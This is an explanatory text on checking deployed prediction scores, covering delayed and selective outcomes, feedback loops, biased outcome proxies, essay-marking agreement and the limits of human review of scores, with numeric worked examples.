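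Rao and colleagues drew the categories from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited experts from outside government, and 157 people at a larger meeting of companies, researchers and evaluators. The team first drafted the categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and revised the draft after participants criticised it. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into the final categories. The report therefore records what practitioners find difficult, mostly with generative AI, and does not test any monitoring method.

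Its main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and they asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. They also said that detecting drift was an unsolved problem. Banks have had workable answers to some of these questions for decades, but companies that run chatbots often lack the clear outcome and thousands of similar cases that banks have with loans.

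In their 2026 review of monitoring in live systems, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a method or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method or tool only offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live use. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA, the American medicines regulator, included a plan for surveillance after launch. The other 91% apparently had no plan for which figure to watch or how large a change should count as a problem.

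## How can a score be checked when the true outcome is late, hidden or altered by the score?

Calculating an error rate, a calibration ratio or an AUC requires knowing the outcome for each person in the sample. A lender may wait two years for that outcome, and it never learns the outcome for the applicants it refuses. Hospital staff try to prevent the event their alarm predicts, and when they succeed, the alarm looks wrong. Sometimes the recorded outcome isn't what the score was meant to predict.

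### Waiting for the outcome

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, and defaults usually appear after about 18 months. If its model goes wrong in January, the lender will have made around 18,000 more loans by the time it can judge January's loans. A university that predicts who will drop out must also wait, often for a whole academic year, to check its predictions.

A default rate based on all defaults so far can be misleading because it mixes loans of different ages. If 1% of borrowers default in their first year and another 4% in their second, a lender with 10,000 two-year-old loans and 10,000 one-year-old loans has 600 defaults, or 3%. If it had made twice as many of the newer loans, it would have 700 defaults in 30,000 loans, or 2.3%. The rate is lower although no borrower is any safer. Comparing each group of loans with earlier groups at the same age avoids this mistake, but the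 lender still has to wait for the loans to reach that age.

A deployer can learn something sooner by using an early proxy, a sign that appears before the outcome and tends to predict it. A lender might count late payments in the first six months, and a university might count missed classes in the first few weeks. In the following example, the lender already knows how 10,000 older loans turned out.

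| | Defaulted later | Did not default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment in the first six months | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| No late payment | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |

Of the borrowers who made a late payment early in the loan, 40% defaulted, compared with 3.16% of the others. If a new group of 10,000 has 700 such borrowers, the lender can expect around 574 defaults (40% of 700 plus 3.16% of 9,300) instead of 500, and it can make this estimate a year early.

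But 300 of the 500 defaults came without any early sign. If the lender starts selling loans whose interest rate jumps after the first year, more people will default after that year, and the proxy will not move. The proxy can also move without any change in borrowers' ability to repay, for example if a fault in the payment software doubles the number of late payments in March.

The lender therefore has to keep checking the proxy as well as the score. Each time a group of loans reaches 18 months, it can recalculate the 40% and the 3% to see whether they still hold. Naveed and colleagues list proxy validation among six areas where monitoring needs to improve.

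### The applicants a lender refuses

Waiting does not reveal whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because that applicant has no loan to repay. In machine learning, a recorded outcome is called a label, and the problem of selective labels arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. The known outcomes therefore do not come from a random sample of defendants.

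Missing outcomes can leave a lender very uncertain about the default rate among all applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, the lender accepts 6,000, and 300 of those default. From its records alone, the lender can tell only that accepting everyone would have led to a default rate between 3% (if no refused applicant defaulted) and 43% (if all of them did).

With selective labels, a lender sees every borrower who defaults but never a refused applicant who would have repaid. If it adjusts its threshold only in response to the errors it can see, it will tend to raise the threshold, and its records will not show how many good applicants it is turning away. Comparisons between subgroups have the same weakness, because two groups can look alike among the accepted and differ widely among the refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls measuring a disparity only among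 accepted people the naive approach. The lender can always measure the share of each group it accepts, because that does not require outcomes.

Doctors have known a version of this problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. A biopsy settles whether a patient has a disease, but doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who tested positive. Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, take a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors then order a biopsy for every patient who tests positive and for one in ten of the rest.

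| | All patients | Patients with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Disease, not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

A hospital that used only the biopsy results would think the test hardly ever misses a case and raises far too many false alarms. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart problems from electrocardiograms, cites similar evidence from machine learning that testing a model only on patients with a recorded outcome can substantially bias the estimate of how well it works for everyone else.

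The hospital can recover the true figures by counting each unflagged patient who had a biopsy as ten, so the 2 missed cases become 20 and the 81 healthy patients become 810. This works only if the doctors chose one in ten unflagged patients at random. If they chose the patients who looked ill, the corrected figure will exaggerate how many cases the test misses.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

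Lenders fill the gap with a family of techniques called reject inference. In a version that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls extrapolation, an analyst fits a model of repayment to the accepted applicants, uses it to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default, and treats these estimates as outcomes. The method depends on an assumption about people with the same data x:

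P(default | x, refused) = P(default | x, accepted)

A bank might receive 1,000 applications that look identical on paper and accept 600, of which 60 default. Reject inference assigns the 400 refused applicants the same 10% risk, which adds 40 defaults. But the loan officers may have refused those 400 because they had heard that the applicants had lost their jobs, which nobody recorded. The true number might then be 120. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, and the 2021 paper notes that a model's average error cannot be determined under selective labels without a further assumption.

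The assumption is safer when a fixed rule makes the decision and staff cannot override it, because then nothing outside the records influences who gets a loan. But if the rule refuses everyone below a score of 200, the bank has no accepted applicants at 180 to learn from and must extrapolate from those with higher scores. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when the decision determines which outcomes are observed, even if the records contain everything that matters. They suggest filling in missing outcomes with the experts' judgement in cases where experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they all share a prejudice, the method copies it into the data. The same approach can be used to check whether a model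 trained on such records is likely to be unreliable.

Checking can also be circular. If a lender tests its model against outcomes supplied by a very similar model, the two will mostly agree.

Some organisations can check a score by using differences in how strict their staff are. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases to them more or less at random. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, remove the 10 with the highest risk scores, and count how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear. Since all 80 outcomes are known, the analyst can compare that number with the number who failed to appear among the strict judge's 80. A bank could do the same with lenient and strict loan officers. The comparison covers only people whom someone accepted, so it cannot test the score on the 10 defendants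 whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

### Lending to people below the threshold

The most reliable way to learn about refused applicants is to accept some of them. If the lender with 4,000 refusals lends to 200 of those applicants at random and 30 default, it can estimate that about 15% of all the refused applicants would have defaulted. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. The estimated default rate for all 10,000 applicants is then about 9%. Without the sample, the lender would know only that the rate was between 3% and 43%.

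These loans hurt the lender and some of the borrowers. If the lender loses 5,000 dollars on each default, the 30 defaults cost it 150,000 dollars, less the interest the other 170 borrowers pay. The 30 borrowers are left with a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record, and the lender had reason to expect this for some of them. But the other 170 got a loan they wanted and could afford. The lender can limit the harm by making these loans smaller and pursuing defaulters less hard, though gentler terms may also change how many people repay.

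The lender can also take most of its sample from just below the threshold, where defaults are less common and the results matter most for deciding whether to move it. For example, it might accept one in ten applicants just below the threshold and one in a hundred far below it. When it calculates averages, it then has to count each borrower in the first group ten times and each in the second a hundred times, so a single default in the second group will shift the result a great deal.

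Random acceptance is harder to defend when other people bear the risk. A court that released high-risk defendants at random would be experimenting on their possible victims, who have not consented and do not benefit. With a fraud score like DUO's, the agency would instead investigate a random sample of people with low scores. Most of them are innocent, and an unannounced home inspection burdens them without helping them. But without such checks, DUO could not have learned whether low-scoring students misused the grant less often than high-scoring ones. A short letter asking for proof of address would be less intrusive and could provide the same information, if the agency can trust the replies.

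### An alarm that prevents what it predicts

A hospital's alarm flags 200 patients, and 100 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The staff respond and save 40. The records then contain 60 deteriorations, so the measured precision (the share of alarms that turn out to be right) is 60 / 200 = 30%, although the true figure is 50%. In general,

measured precision = true precision × (1 − share of deteriorations prevented)

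| Patients saved, out of 100 | Deteriorations on record | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 30% |
| 80 | 20 | 10% |

When staff act on the alarm and prevent harm, its measured precision falls, so a manager who watched only that number could switch off a very useful system. Mistaking a rise in precision for an improvement is more dangerous. If tired nurses start to ignore the alarm, measured precision climbs from 30% back to 50%, and a control chart would show an improvement while 40 more patients come to harm.

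Other measures, such as the miss rate, are distorted too. Suppose another 50 patients deteriorate without triggering an alarm. The alarm misses 50 of 150 cases, or 33%, but the records show 50 of 110, or 45%, because they omit 40 of the cases it caught.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar case, in which a score predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment within five days. If they mostly book appointments for high-risk patients, measured precision is too low, and a monitoring chart may raise false alarms or take longer to detect a real fault.

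Retraining on these records makes things worse. The new model assigns patients like the 200 a 30% risk. If the alarm's threshold is 40%, it no longer flags them, the staff no longer treat them early, and 100 deteriorate instead of 60. Retraining on those records raises the estimated risk back to 50%, and the alarm returns. The hospital could alternate for years, with 40 additional deteriorations in every period without the alarm, even though each new model would accurately summarize the records before it.

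### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes predictions that make themselves inaccurate, like the hospital alarm, from self-fulfilling ones. A lender that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate makes their payments harder to afford, so more of them default and the score looks right. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because of the patient's earlier high-risk score. A self-fulfilling score is especially hard to detect because it performs well on every measure that uses outcomes.

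People also change their own data to get a better score, for instance by closing a credit card before they apply for a loan. The 2026 survey includes this as part of the same phenomenon. A feedback loop forms when the provider then trains the next version on data that the current version has influenced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a cycle from the model to the environment and back into the training data.

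According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Franco Modigliani and other scholars answered that a forecaster could in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. This requires only that the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the prediction changes.

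The hospital alarm has a sudden jump at its threshold. A prediction of 50% leads to treatment and an outcome of 30%, while a prediction of 30% leads to no treatment and an outcome of 50%. No prediction can come true, which is why retraining goes back and forth. Now suppose that staff have no threshold and put in more effort the higher the predicted risk p, so that they prevent a share 0.8 × p of the deteriorations. The outcome is then

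0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × p)

A prediction of 50% again prevents 40% of the deteriorations and leaves a rate of 30%. But a prediction of about 36% leaves a rate of about 36%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Researchers call a model stable if it is still the best fit to the data its own use produces.

The stable model is calibrated, but it is worse for the patients. Around 71 of the 200 patients deteriorate when the prediction is 36%, compared with 60 when it is 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that calibrated predictions of this kind are always achievable and can be found efficiently, but are not always desirable. Calibration against the recorded outcome is therefore a poor goal for a score meant to prevent that outcome.

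Feedback and selective labels can occur together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which every model in use accepts only one type of person, all of whom turn out well. The data therefore never include anyone else, and retraining on the accepted cases can move the model arbitrarily far from the stable solution.

### Withheld alarms and staggered launches

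Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(0) without treatment and Y(1) with it, and the hospital observes only one. To measure the alarm's true precision, the hospital needs to know Y(0) for the patients the alarm flags.

The most direct way is to withhold some alarms at random. If the software hides 20 of the 200 alarms, about 10 of those patients will deteriorate, which shows that the true precision is about 50%. But the staff could have prevented about 4 of those 10 deteriorations, and 20 cases give only a rough estimate. To estimate the precision to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 96 alarms, and about 19 patients would deteriorate whom the staff could have protected. Few ethics committees would allow this for an alarm that everyone believes works. It is easier to justify if nobody knows whether the alarm helps, if the intervention is minor, such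 as a text message reminder, or if there are too few nurses to answer every alarm and a lottery decides which ones they answer.

Before launch, a hospital can run the whole system silently, calculating every score but showing it to nobody, so that patients receive the care they would have had without it. The hospital can then measure the system's initial precision without the scores affecting the result, which it needs to recognise a fault present from the start. A silent run cannot predict everything that will happen after launch. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that a real alarm changes the patient's treatment, which changes the later data and how many further alarms the patient triggers. The paper's larger objection is that neither precision nor sensitivity measures how many bad outcomes the model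 prevents. For example, an alarm with 50% precision prevents none if the staff have no effective treatment.

A staggered rollout can measure the alarm's benefit. Suppose a hospital introduces the alarm in two of its ten wards each month, in random order, and runs it silently in the others. In the wards that are still waiting, 50% of flagged patients deteriorate, compared with 30% in the wards with a working alarm. This difference of 20 percentage points corresponds to the 40 patients saved out of 200. Few hospitals can train the staff of every ward at once, so some patients would have had to wait anyway. With only ten wards, however, one unusual ward can distort the result, and nurses who move between wards may take what they have learned with them. The comparison also ends when the last ward joins. To check the alarm three years later, the hospital could compare patients just above the threshold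 with patients just below it, who have nearly the same risk but no alarm, although this covers only a narrow range of scores.

### Learning from untreated patients

Some flagged patients go untreated even without an experiment, and a hospital can use their outcomes to estimate Y(0). In the example, suppose staff treat 160 of the 200 flagged patients and not the other 40. If the 40 are typical, 20 of them will deteriorate, which gives the true precision of 50%. But experienced nurses tend to leave the healthier patients untreated. If only 8 of the 40 deteriorate for that reason, the estimate falls to 20%, even lower than the uncorrected 30%. The records contain 60 deteriorations in both cases, so the hospital can't tell from the total whether the 40 were typical.

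Statisticians can adjust for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. If staff treat 80% of patients with a certain set of test results, each untreated patient with those results counts as five. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes two practical problems with this method. Nobody knows the exact weights, because they depend on how much clinicians trust the alarm, which changes with experience. Also, if staff treat 99% of the most seriously ill patients, each untreated one counts as a hundred, and the chart starts to give false alarms.

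One proposal is to monitor only the untreated patients and compare outcomes among those with the same predicted risk. This gives valid results under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. The second, weaker assumption allows nurses to leave healthier patients untreated, as long as they favor them to the same degree over time. If the untreated patients always deteriorate 30 percentage points less often than the whole group would without treatment, the hospital doesn't know the true risk, but it can still tell when the risk changes, because the constant difference cancels out. This second assumption fails if nurses become better at judging which patients to leave untreated.

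The method also needs untreated patients. If doctors come to trust the score so much that they treat everyone it flags, no evidence remains of what would have happened without treatment, and a fault can go undetected for longer. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues applied their chart to a score that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the covid-19 pandemic for a version of the score that nobody had updated, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

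All these adjustments depend on assumptions about why staff treated some patients and not others, so a hospital should at least record who saw an alarm, when they saw it, and what they did next. Many organisations do not yet do this, and Rao and colleagues list capturing the feedback loops between people and AI systems among the challenges practitioners still face.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

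A score can predict its recorded outcome well and still fail the people it was built for. A well-known example is a commercial score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

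The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

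The system did not use race as an input. The fault lay in the outcome its developers had chosen. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons given in the study include difficulty getting to a doctor, mistrust and discrimination. Patients who need treatment and don't get it have low recorded costs, so the model underestimated the needs of such patients.

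A hospital that checked the score against cost would have found nothing wrong, even if it had compared Black and white patients every month for years. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The two groups' costs differed by only 3% to 4% at the same score, and more cases would have made the hospital more confident that nothing was wrong. It could discover the fault only by comparing the score with a measure other than cost, such as diagnoses, blood pressure or blood sugar.

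Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
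| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models performed similarly overall, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect outcome, because a doctor has to see a patient to diagnose them. People with poor access to care probably have more illnesses than their records show, so the true gap may have been wider than the study could measure. The researchers also had to check whether the score had changed patients' health through the care programme. A large improvement among enrolled patients would have made their later health a bad test of the score, but several checks found no large effect.

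The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, but kept the same inputs and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the score as Impact Pro, to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. That was true, but the problem was that the model was designed to predict cost. *Representational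 Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that under a conventional test of validity, cost would have counted as a reliable measure and the model would have passed.

Wyden (2024), the chair of the Senate finance committee, explained the failure at a hearing by saying that "there was nobody watching", but even a diligent analyst who watched only costs would have missed it. In written testimony for the same hearing, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He proposed that public health programmes should refuse to pay for a product that predicts cost if its developer advertises it as a measure of health needs, and that each product should be tested on independent data, overall and by group. In *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, an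 expert panel convened by two American health agencies, call an algorithm unbiased if patients who receive the same score have the same basic needs. A hospital can test this only if it measures needs separately from cost.

### Essays, where the truth is a judgement

An essay has no later event that settles what mark it deserved. The nearest thing to an outcome is the judgement of a competent reader, and competent readers disagree. A school that uses automated marking can still check it by blind double scoring:

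1. Draw essays at random from everything the system has marked, including those that nobody has complained about.
2. Have two trained markers mark each one separately, without seeing the system's mark or each other's.
3. Compare the system with each marker, and the markers with each other.

The markers must not see the system's mark, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just read, and the comparison would then overstate how closely they agree with the system. The sample must be random rather than drawn from appeals, because appealed essays are unusual and students rarely appeal against a mark that is too high.

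The percentage of essays on which two markers agree is a misleading measure. In this example, a teacher and a system each pass or fail 500 essays.

| | System passes | System fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 410 | 30 | 440 |
| Teacher fails | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

They agree on 430 essays, or 86%. But both pass nearly everyone, so they would often agree by luck. The teacher passes 88% and the system 90%. If they decided independently, both would pass an essay 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2% of the time and both would fail it 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of the time, which makes 80.4% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

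κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.29

The value of 0.29 is low because the system passed 40 of the 60 essays that the teacher failed, which is not apparent from the 86%. For marks on a longer scale, a weighted version of kappa penalises a difference of one grade much less than a difference of four.

Kappa also depends on how common each result is. If the teacher and the system each passed half the essays and again agreed on 86%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. Kappa may therefore rise or fall when a school's pass rate changes from one year to the next, even if the marking is as careful as before. The school should also look at the full table and at the average difference between the system's marks and the teachers', which shows whether the system has become stricter.

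The agreement between the two human markers gives the school a realistic target for the system. If their kappa is 0.55, a system at 0.50 agrees with a teacher about as well as another teacher would, but a system at 0.29 does not. Teachers' standards also drift, so it helps to mix in some essays from earlier years that a panel has already marked. If this year's markers give those essays lower marks than the panel did, the change is in the teachers' standards rather than the software.

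If teachers share a dislike of a certain dialect and the system has learned from their marks, the teachers and the system will agree closely even when their marks are wrong. A university could instead check the marks against how well students do in later courses, but it would have to wait a year or more and would have no results for the students who failed and left.

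## Does human review of individual scores catch a system's errors?

Blind double scoring works because the markers do not know the system's mark and because someone adds up the differences. Most human review of scores has neither feature. A caseworker, doctor or teacher sees the score next to the person's file, then keeps or changes it. Many organisations treat this kind of review as their main protection against a faulty system.

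### What a single file can show

A reviewer can use facts that the system never received. A teacher may know that a pupil missed a month of lessons through illness, and a benefits officer may notice that the income on a claimant's record belongs to her brother. The reviewer can then correct that person's result before it does harm, which is not possible by monitoring a monthly error rate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is very critical of human review but cites an evaluation in which it worked. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that scores reports of possible neglect.

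Small errors spread over thousands of cases are much harder to catch by reviewing individual scores. Suppose a system marks every essay 2 points too low on a 100-point scale, and a teacher's mark for a single essay varies around the correct mark with a standard deviation of 8 points. A teacher who would have given 64 sees a 62 and has no reason to object. Over 400 essays, the standard error of the average difference is 8 / √400 = 0.4 points, so a 2-point average gap would be clear, but nobody calculates that average during case review. If 300 students needed those 2 points to pass, 300 reviewers could each find a fail defensible.

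*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a person corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist changes one patient's report. In the systemic layer, someone examines days or weeks of results together and can have the system retrained or redesigned. This layer includes monitoring for drift and for unfairness between groups. A third layer is the enforcement of laws and contracts.

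### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers also make mistakes in cases they could have judged correctly. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. An oncologist who waited for Pennsylvania's prompts and so never asked a dying patient about her wishes made an error of omission. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

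How often people agree with a system does not show whether they have either tendency. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. To see how little this figure shows, suppose a system sorts 1,000 people into high and low risk and gets 50 of them wrong.

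| What the reviewer does | Agreement with the system | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 50 |
| Overrides exactly the 50 wrong scores | 95% | 0 |
| Overrides 50 scores at random | 95% | 95 |

In the last row, the reviewer corrects two or three errors by luck and makes about 47 correct scores wrong. An organisation that requires its staff to disagree with the system more often, as some guidance does, could get the result in either of the last two rows.

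Green finds evidence of both kinds of failure in policing and the courts. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased the number of people in jail. Their overrides also added racial bias, because they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

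Expertise gives reviewers only limited protection against a system's errors. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and they made worse choices when they received a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation. These explanations made the bad advice more convincing, although explanations might be expected to help a reviewer spot a mistake.

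In experiments with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether reviewers filter out discrimination. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system that was not, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer could hardly rely on such reviewers to correct a biased score.

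### The same wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

In most of these studies, people might have followed the advice simply because it was advice, whoever gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of an AI label. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. They randomly assigned each teacher a label and one of two versions of the work. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and the fair grade was 2. A checklist stated which answers were correct, so every teacher could work out the fair grade.

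The teachers then gave their own grade. The experiment's main measure, which it calls the grading fairness gap, is the distance from the fair grade:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 in either version.

| | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
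| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers therefore corrected an unfairly low grade less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper reports this as a gap 22% larger, which is a difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. That difference is adjusted for the teachers' age, experience, region and similar characteristics. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20, or 14%.

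The difference between the labels was not significant for lenient grades. But the range of uncertainty includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so the experiment does not establish that the label stops mattering when a grade is too high.

A bigger problem than the label was that teachers left much of the error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had given the grade. When that grade was harsh, they ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average, so nearly half of the original 3-point error remained. About two thirds remained when it was lenient. All the teachers had the checklist in front of them. No group graded the same work without a suggested grade, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the remaining error was due to the suggestion.

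The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the ranges overlap. Even so, a school has no reason to assume that its most technically confident staff will be best at checking an automated grader.

The reason for the effect is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of it to teachers' belief in the grader's ability, which they asked about after the grading. But teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions, which fits poorly with this explanation. The effect itself is more certain because the study assigned the labels at random. In real marking, teachers have no checklist and are tired and in a hurry, which could make them more or less deferential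 than they were in the study.

### Does a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Results like these worry Green because so many rules depend on the reviewer. He collected 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 insist that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument against them has four steps:

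1. The policies assume that people can find and correct an algorithm's errors.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. Agencies can nevertheless present the reviewer as a safeguard, so they adopt systems that they would otherwise have to improve or give up.
4. When a system does harm, the blame falls on the reviewer and not on the people who chose the system.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. An organisation installs a machine because it does a job better than a person, then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. To override a risk score usefully, a caseworker must recognise when the score is wrong, even though it predicts better than she does. This is harder than making her own prediction.

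A case in Detroit illustrates the fourth step. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the chief had chosen to use the system, and he himself said it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also thinks the policies contradict themselves. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS reoffending score as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a court has no reason to use a score that must not change any decision, and that if the score may change decisions, the court should make sure it is accurate, because judges' discretion will not correct its errors.

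The second step is strongest where the reviewer and the system make the same prediction from the same information, and weaker where the reviewer has additional facts, as the Allegheny staff apparently did. The third step rests on telling examples, but Green does not measure how many agencies would have dropped a system if they couldn't point to a reviewer.

His alternative is institutional oversight in two stages. An agency first has to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. It must show that the use does not violate fundamental rights, that the decision suits fixed rules, and that the algorithm is accurate and open to inspection. If staff are to review the scores, the agency also needs experimental evidence that they decide better with the algorithm than without it. Until it has this evidence, it should assume that the review does not work. The public or an elected body then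 approves or rejects the plan. This second stage is modeled on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

However, approval before launch cannot reveal drift that happens later. Green asks agencies for a plan to keep checking how staff use the algorithm, including whose scores they override. An agency would need a similar plan for checking the scores themselves, or it could win approval in an open vote and then stop monitoring the system.

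### Conditions for effective review

The EDPS is more hopeful than Green about human review, though it accepts many of his criticisms. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and others, and gives its own examples of what happens when one is missing.

| Condition | Example of its absence |
|---|---|
| A practical way to intervene | Polish job advisers could change an automated classification of jobseekers, but had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so |
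| Enough information to judge the score | Judges and police in the Basque Country lacked the training to interpret a score for partner violence |
| Authority to disagree | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam grades had no power to change the algorithm, which lowered about 40% of teachers' predicted grades |
| The intention to protect people | Australian officials worked to targets for the number of debt notices, and many sent out automated notices without a proper check |

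Gaube and colleagues break the reviewer's task down further. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to act, and there must be an action that would help. They turned these conditions into a template and tried it on four examples, including hiring. In the hiring example, the template showed that two people were responsible for the same check, so each might leave it to the other. Gaube and colleagues also warn that people who rely on a system get less practice and may lose the skill they need to check it.

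A deployer can organise review to meet some of these conditions. It can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score. It can give the same case to two people who do not know each other's answer. It can also plant errors, as airport software does when it inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert.

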